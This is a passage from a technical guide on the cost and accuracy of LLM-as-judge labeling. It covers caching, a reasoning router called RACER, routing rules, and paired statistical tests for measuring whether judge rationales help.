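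Detailed instructions are therefore a particularly cheap way to improve a judge. In Lee and colleagues' label-only tests, these instructions added roughly 400 tokens to the prompt and raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 points. Each additional match would cost about 12 cents at Sonnet's normal input price, or less than a cent with caching.

Caching also saves money when a judge writes several rationales for the same prompt, because the first call stores the prompt and later calls reuse it. On Sonnet, caching would cut the cost of 16 short rationales per order from $73 to $26 per 1,000 labels. With 982 tokens of reasoning in each rationale, it would cut the cost only from $367 to $321, because caching doesn't lower the cost of output tokens.

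A few details can reduce these savings.

- Only an identical beginning counts. The prompts for the two response orders differ from the first response onward, so the instructions and the user's request should come before the responses.
- Stored text expires. Anthropic allows developers to combine caching with the batch discount, but if the two calls of the two-step procedure go into separate batches, the text may be gone before the second call. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal input price.
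- A provider may not cache a very short prompt. The usage record shows how many tokens a call actually read from the cache.

Claude Haiku 5.5's prices rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which could affect a judge that reads long recordings of AI agents. Prices also change quickly, so it is worth recalculating costs before a large run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did.

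### A router that decides when to reason

Reasoning mode helps much more on some comparisons than on others, so a developer can save money by using it selectively. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model called RACER to do this. For each comparison, RACER uses a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses to select either lengthy reasoning or a short explanation from the same judge model.

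RACER's basic goal is to get as many verdicts right as possible without exceeding an average budget. Let z be a comparison, l its correct label and a the choice of mode, with a = 1 for reasoning. The reward r is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the cost. The router π then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(z, a, l)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(z, a)\right] \le C$$

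A budget of C allows an average of C times as many tokens per comparison as a short explanation uses. If reasoning uses 6.25 times as many tokens as a short explanation, a budget of C = 4 is enough for reasoning on about 57% of comparisons and short explanations on the rest. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, whose reasoning uses 19 times as many tokens, the same budget allows reasoning on only about 17%.

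The usual solution is to assign a weight λ to each unit of cost and have the router choose reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds λ times the extra cost. With λ = 0.02 and 5.25 extra units, reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by at least 10.5 percentage points. The question about the cyclist's average speed would probably meet that threshold, but the one about why Mars looks red would not, because the judge gets it right without reasoning.

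A router trained on one mix of comparisons may do badly on another. It may also overspend if the new comparisons need longer reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore train RACER for the worst mix ρ̃ within a set U of mixes that are similar to the training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\tilde\rho \in U} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}\left[r(z, a, l)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho \in U} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}\left[c(z, a)\right] \le C$$

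Similarity here means a low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training works as follows.

1. The judge labels every training comparison in both modes. The researchers record whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
2. The router chooses a mode for each comparison in a small batch.
3. The algorithm gives more weight to comparisons with wrong verdicts when it calculates accuracy, and more weight to expensive ones when it calculates cost. In the main experiment, a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as a right one.
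4. The router adjusts its choices to increase the weighted accuracy minus λ times the weighted cost. A small bonus for randomness keeps it from settling on fixed choices too early.
5. The algorithm raises λ if the router is over budget and lowers it if there is money left, then moves on to the next batch.
6. At the end, the researchers keep the version that was most accurate on separate validation data while staying within the budget.

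The researchers prove that an idealized version of this process converges to a single best router. The proof needs further assumptions to fully cover the neural network they used.

The RACER router was trained on 40,000 comparisons, half of them about mathematics or code, and tested on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The table shows results for the pair of Llama-family judges, one ordinary and one trained to reason. The random router used reasoning as often as RACER did but picked which comparisons to use it on at random.

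| Method | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Random, matching RACER with a budget of 2 | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Random, matching RACER with a budget of 3 | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 2, RACER got nearly all the benefit of always reasoning at half the cost. The random router's results imply that both routers used reasoning on about 45% of comparisons. RACER cost less than the random router, so it must have favored comparisons that needed shorter reasoning. With a budget of 3, RACER was slightly more accurate than a judge that always reasoned, which is possible because reasoning makes some verdicts worse.

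RACER's lead over other trained routers was smaller. With a budget of 4, it scored 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with the three Qwen3 judges, between 0.6 and 1.1 points above the best of three existing methods. Some of those methods had lower average costs, which may explain part of the gap. The fairest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF on Qwen3-4B, where both had an average cost of 3.4 and RACER scored 85.8% to RouteLLM-MF's 84.7%.

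Prompting the judge to report whether it needed to reason saved almost no compute compared with always reasoning, because all three Qwen3 judges answered yes more than 99% of the time.

The evidence that the cost safeguard prevents overspending is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy results. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained routers on safety comparisons where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a short explanation, then used them on a set where it cost 4.7 times as much. The router with the safeguard stayed within its budget but was less accurate than those without it. They switched the safeguard off for the main benchmarks, where the Llama router slightly exceeded its budget of 2.

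A router also has to save enough money to cover the cost of training it. At Sonnet's prices, judging 40,000 comparisons once in each mode would cost about $590, assuming 157 tokens for a short explanation and 982 for reasoning. If the router then used reasoning on 45% of pairs, it would save about $9 per 1,000 labels and recover that cost after roughly 65,000 labels. Training the router also requires comparisons with known winners. A simple rule is more practical for a smaller run.

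### Simpler rules for choosing pairs

One rule uses the two runs that order swapping already requires. A label-only judge compares the responses in both orders, and the developer accepts the label if the verdicts agree. If they conflict, the pair goes to a reasoning judge, which also sees both orders. When a share f of pairs conflict,

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost}_{\text{label-only}} + f \times \text{cost}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

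At PaLM 2 L's conflict rate of 18% on summaries, the rule would cost $7.45 per 1,000 labels on Sonnet, about a third of the $22.96 it would cost to reason about every pair. At PaLM 2 XS's 56%, it would cost $16.18. Both PaLM 2 judges wrote rationales, so a label-only judge may have a different conflict rate.

A conflict normally produces a tie, which counts as half a correct label. If the reasoning judge got 75% of the conflicting pairs right, the rule would add 18% × (75 − 50), or 4.5 points. The gain would be smaller if averaging the two label-only distributions already picked the right response in more than half of these pairs.

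The rule misses mistakes that the judge makes in both orders, as a label-only judge might in the cyclist example. A developer can cover this gap by sending every pair that contains a calculation or code to the reasoning judge, even when the first two verdicts agree.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare RACER with either rule. Because reasoning helps most in mathematics and coding, a filter for those subjects might achieve much of RACER's gain without training.

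### A larger judge, more pairs or human labels

In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, switching from PaLM 2 S to PaLM 2 L raised agreement by 4.2 points, while adding a rationale to PaLM 2 L's label-only prompt raised it by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Moving from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 doubles the price, adding $3.32 per 1,000 labels for label-only judging. If the move brought the same 4.2 points, each additional match would cost about 8 cents, compared with 20 cents for each one gained by adding a short rationale on Sonnet. But two current models may differ much less than those two PaLM models did, especially on matters of taste.

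Among the Qwen3 judges, whether a larger judge beats a smaller one with reasoning depends on the models. The 4-billion-parameter judge with short explanations beat the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning by 3.6 points and generated far less text. But the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning beat the 8-billion-parameter judge without it by 4.3 points.

The cost of labeling also depends on how often the judge runs. Lee and colleagues note that even a very large judge need not be too expensive in ordinary RLAIF, because it labels each pair once, before reinforcement learning begins. When the judge instead scores every new response during training, the cost continues throughout the run. They used their smallest model when they tested this approach, to save computation.

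Another option is to keep the cheap labels and collect more of them. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in a share w of comparisons, and a judge labels each comparison correctly with probability a. If its mistakes favor neither system, the share of labels for A will be

$$0.5 + (2a - 1)(w - 0.5)$$

Mistakes shrink A's measured lead by a factor of 2a − 1, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. The number of pairs needed to detect the lead is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². Raising a from 77.4% to 78.0%, as the rationale did on summaries, helps about as much as labeling 4% more pairs. A 61-token rationale adds 37% to the cost on Sonnet, so the money would be better spent on more label-only pairs.

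Even Qwen3-4B's 4.5-point gain from reasoning is worth only about 30% more pairs by this measure, and in the earlier example reasoning multiplied the cost by 3.6. But the calculation assumes mistakes are random. If a judge systematically favors polished wrong answers, more labels only repeat the error. New pairs also require new responses, which cost money to generate. The table shows how many labels $100 buys at the full prices above.

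| Method | Labels for $100 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet, label-only | 30,100 |
| Sonnet, 61-token rationale | 22,000 |
| Opus, label-only | 15,100 |
| Sonnet, reasoning only after a conflict (18% of pairs) | 13,400 |
| Sonnet, 982 tokens of reasoning on every pair | 4,400 |
| People, at the 2023 estimate | 149 |

Human labels are so expensive by comparison that it makes sense to buy them for specific purposes. Some are needed to test the judge. Using three labelers per pair instead of one raised agreement on the Reddit summaries by five percentage points. At $0.67 per label, the two extra labels per pair would cost about $27 for each additional match.

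Mixing human and AI labels does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer on human labels and another on both kinds. People preferred the human-label summarizer to the original model 74% of the time and the mixed-label summarizer 71% of the time, a difference that was not significant. People had already labeled the whole dataset, so the experiment does not show what a few human labels would add to a mostly AI-labeled one. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's responses.

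People could also label the pairs that the AI judges cannot settle. At a conflict rate of 18%, sending them every conflict would cost about $121 per 1,000 pairs, more than having GPT-6 Astra reason at length about all 1,000. If a reasoning judge first resolved four fifths of the conflicts, people could label the remaining 36 pairs for about $24.

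## Measuring the gain on your own comparisons

Published results vary by judge and task on whether a rationale helps or hurts, and by how much, so they are a poor guide to a new judge on new data. A developer can measure the effect directly by having the judge label the same pairs with and without a rationale and comparing both sets of labels with human labels.

### Counting corrected and spoiled labels

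The test pairs should be a random sample of the pairs the judge will later label. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The developer needs the second, which an unrepresentative test set can't provide.

Both runs use the same judge, criteria, response orders and method of reading the label. The only difference is that one prompt asks for a rationale before the verdict. After combining the two orders into one label per pair, the developer sorts the pairs into four groups:

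| | Rationale-first matches the human | Rationale-first does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Label-only matches** | Both right | Spoiled by the rationale (c) |
| **Label-only does not match** | Corrected by the rationale (b) | Both wrong |

Pairs on which both formats are right, or both wrong, add the same amount to each format's agreement and cancel out. For n pairs, the gain is therefore

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

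With two possible labels and no ties, every change either corrects a label or spoils it. The gain therefore cannot exceed the share of labels that change, (b + c)/n. If adding a rationale changes 3% of labels, it can add at most three percentage points, and only if every change is a correction. A developer can calculate this limit before paying for any human labels.

If the rationale made the judge neither better nor worse, each changed label would be equally likely to be a correction or a spoiled label, like a coin flip. The difference b − c would then typically vary by √(b + c), so the test statistic is

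$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. This is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it to compare two ways of scoring the same model on the same pairs.

For example, Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points on summaries, or 49 net corrections on 3,500 pairs. They do not report how many labels changed, so the table assumes two possible rates.

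| Labels changed | Corrected | Spoiled | z | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 151 | 2.6 | 0.4 to 2.4 points |
| 20% | 375 | 326 | 1.85 | −0.1 to 2.9 points |

The interval is roughly the gain ± 1.96 × √(b + c)/n. The result in the second row is compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of almost three points, so it doesn't show that the rationale has no effect.

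A common mistake is to compare the two agreement percentages as if they came from different sets of pairs. In this example, that gives a z of only 1.4, no matter how few labels changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free" and recommends paired differences wherever feasible.

The formula for z is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few labels change. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, switches to an exact test when fewer than 25 pairs change. However, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact test has considerably less power than a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. With 14 corrections and five spoiled labels, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.064 and mid-p gives 0.041. These fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold,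 so the developer should choose the version before seeing the results.

### How many pairs the test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a difference of a given size. If d is the share of labels that change and g is the true gain, an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

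| Labels changed | 1.4-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 pairs | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 6,000 | 1,300 | 460 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 1,700 | 620 |
| 30% | 12,000 | 2,600 | 930 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. If 15% of labels change, detecting the 0.6-point gain that Lee and colleagues found with detailed instructions would take about 33,000 pairs. At that rate, a test on their roughly 3,500 pairs would have detected a true gain of 1.4 points only 57% of the time.

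People don't have to label all 6,000 pairs. The judge can label them in both formats, and people then label only the 900 or so on which the two verdicts differ. At the 2023 estimate of $0.67 per human label, that costs about $600 instead of $4,000. The raters should not know which format chose which response. Labels for those 900 pairs are enough to calculate the gain, but measuring the judge's overall agreement with people still requires human labels for a random sample of all the pairs.

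A small pilot can estimate d, but it estimates the gain poorly. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a comparison of AI diagnoses in intensive care, used a 30-case pilot to plan its sample. One model was right and the other wrong in seven cases, and the reverse was true in four. Those counts imply a difference of 10 points, but the researchers planned for 18, the gap between the accuracies they reported for the pilot. By Kotawala's formula, detecting a 10-point difference at the study's stricter significance level would take about 430 cases, but the researchers calculated a minimum of 156. It is safer to use the pilot only for d and to set g to the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the rationales.

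General-purpose sample-size calculators can also lead to too small a sample. Kotawala tried five tools and formulas on a comparison between 65% and 60% accuracy that needed 1,028 paired questions. Three of them report the sample size for one group, so he got 515 when he applied a common adjustment for pairing to their output.

All of these formulas treat the pairs as independent. They are not independent if several come from the same prompt, as in MT-Bench. A rationale that misreads the question may spoil many of them at once. Following Miller's method for related questions, the developer can count the corrections and spoiled labels for each prompt k and use

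$$z = \frac{\sum_k (b_k - c_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (b_k - c_k)^2}}$$

A prompt with five corrections and no spoiled labels then adds 25 instead of 5 to the sum under the square root. Miller found that, on one reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the margin of error of a model's score.

### How errors in human labels hide a gain

Suppose a judge chooses the better response 80% of the time without a rationale and 85% with one, but 20% of the human labels are wrong at random. The judge matches a human label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured agreement is

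$$\text{measured} = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e = e + (1 - 2e)\,a$$

where a is the judge's true accuracy and e is the human error rate. Measured agreement is 68% without the rationale and 71% with it, so a true gain of five points appears as three. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives the same kind of straight-line relationship for classifiers in general. Random errors shrink the gain, but they do not change which format is better on average.

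The errors do make the gain harder to detect. They shrink the measured gain but don't affect how many labels the rationale changes, so if it changes 15% of labels, the test needs about 1,300 pairs instead of 460. Dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e gives an estimate of the true gain, but it widens the confidence interval by the same factor and leaves z unchanged.

Only human errors on the changed pairs matter, and the error rate there may be well above average, because a rationale is more likely to change the label on a close call. If people are wrong on 35% of those pairs, the five-point gain shrinks to 1.5 points, even if they are right on nearly all the others. The gain also shrinks on matters of taste, where nobody is wrong. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, moving the label from the minority choice to the majority choice gains only 0.2 matches on average.

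Using three raters per pair reduces the errors, but labeling more pairs once each is cheaper if more pairs are available. If raters err independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and the five-point gain appears as four. The test then needs about 43% fewer pairs than with one rater, but three times as many labels per pair, or about 70% more labels in total.

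More labels do not help when people and the judge miss the same errors. If hurried raters overlook the invented Giardia diagnosis and prefer Summary 1, a rationale that catches it will appear to make the label worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes more generally that a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. The developer should therefore use verified answers instead of votes for comparisons with a checkable answer.

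### Separate results for each kind of comparison

An overall result can hide two opposite effects. Suppose a test set has 500 mathematics pairs, on which rationales raise accuracy by six points, and 1,500 conversational pairs, on which they lower it by two. The net gain of 30 correct labels in mathematics cancels the net loss of 30 in conversation, so overall accuracy doesn't change. The developer would do best to use rationales only for mathematics.

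At a minimum, the report should separate comparisons with a checkable answer, comparisons that depend on following an instruction, and matters of taste. Yagubyan's small experiment also suggests that the type of task matters, since task type explained more of the variation in unstable verdicts than the choice of judge did.

Tests on smaller groups can detect only larger effects. With 500 pairs and 15% of labels changing, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about five points. Testing many groups also makes false positives more likely. With five groups and no real effects, there is a 23% chance at least one will pass the 5% threshold. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of groups. For five groups, this raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.58 and the number of pairs needed per group by about half. The developer should define the groups before looking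 at the results, since almost any data set contains some subset on which the rationale seems to help.

### Differences that can spoil the test

The statistics measure the difference between two runs, whatever caused it. Several published comparisons changed something besides the rationale.

**Instructions.** Both prompts should list the same criteria. A request for a rationale can name criteria that the label-only prompt lacks, as may have happened with Lee and colleagues' short instructions. The developer should also spend equal effort on both prompts, because rewriting one ten times and the other not at all will favor the rewritten one. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends choosing prompts on one set of data and reporting results on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most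 common and consequential mistakes.

Lee and colleagues compared one greedy rationale with 16 sampled at higher temperatures, so their test of self-consistency changed both the number of rationales and the temperature. Temperature can alter a score even when the judge writes no rationale. Miller gives an example in which a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. Sampled answers are right 67% of the time, and the most probable answer is right 75% of the time. If a test took the most probable label in one format and a sampled verdict in the other, a difference like this could look like an effect of the rationale.

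**Missing labels.** A label-only judge rarely fails to produce a label, but a judge that writes a rationale first can reach the output limit before its verdict or give the verdict in a form that the software can't read. If this happens on 3% of pairs and the software counts them as wrong, a judge with 78% agreement loses 2.3 points, more than any gain in Lee and colleagues' main table. Dropping those pairs can also bias the result, because long rationales may be more common on hard comparisons. A better approach is to rerun the failed pairs with a higher limit and report how many failed.

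If the label-only judge does hidden reasoning before it answers, the measured gain from rationales can be too small. The developer should check both runs for reasoning tokens, unless both are meant to use reasoning mode.

Both runs should also use the same provider and model version, and preferably be done at the same time, because NAAIMES warns that a model's capabilities can differ materially between providers.

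Repeating the label-only run can expose some of these problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar "null test", which compares two samples from the same model, with no real effect to find. Some labels may change even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. If 4% change between identical runs and 10% change when the judge adds a rationale, much of the 10% may be noise. A z well outside −2 to 2 in the repeat would suggest a fault in the set-up, which the developer should fix before testing the rationale.
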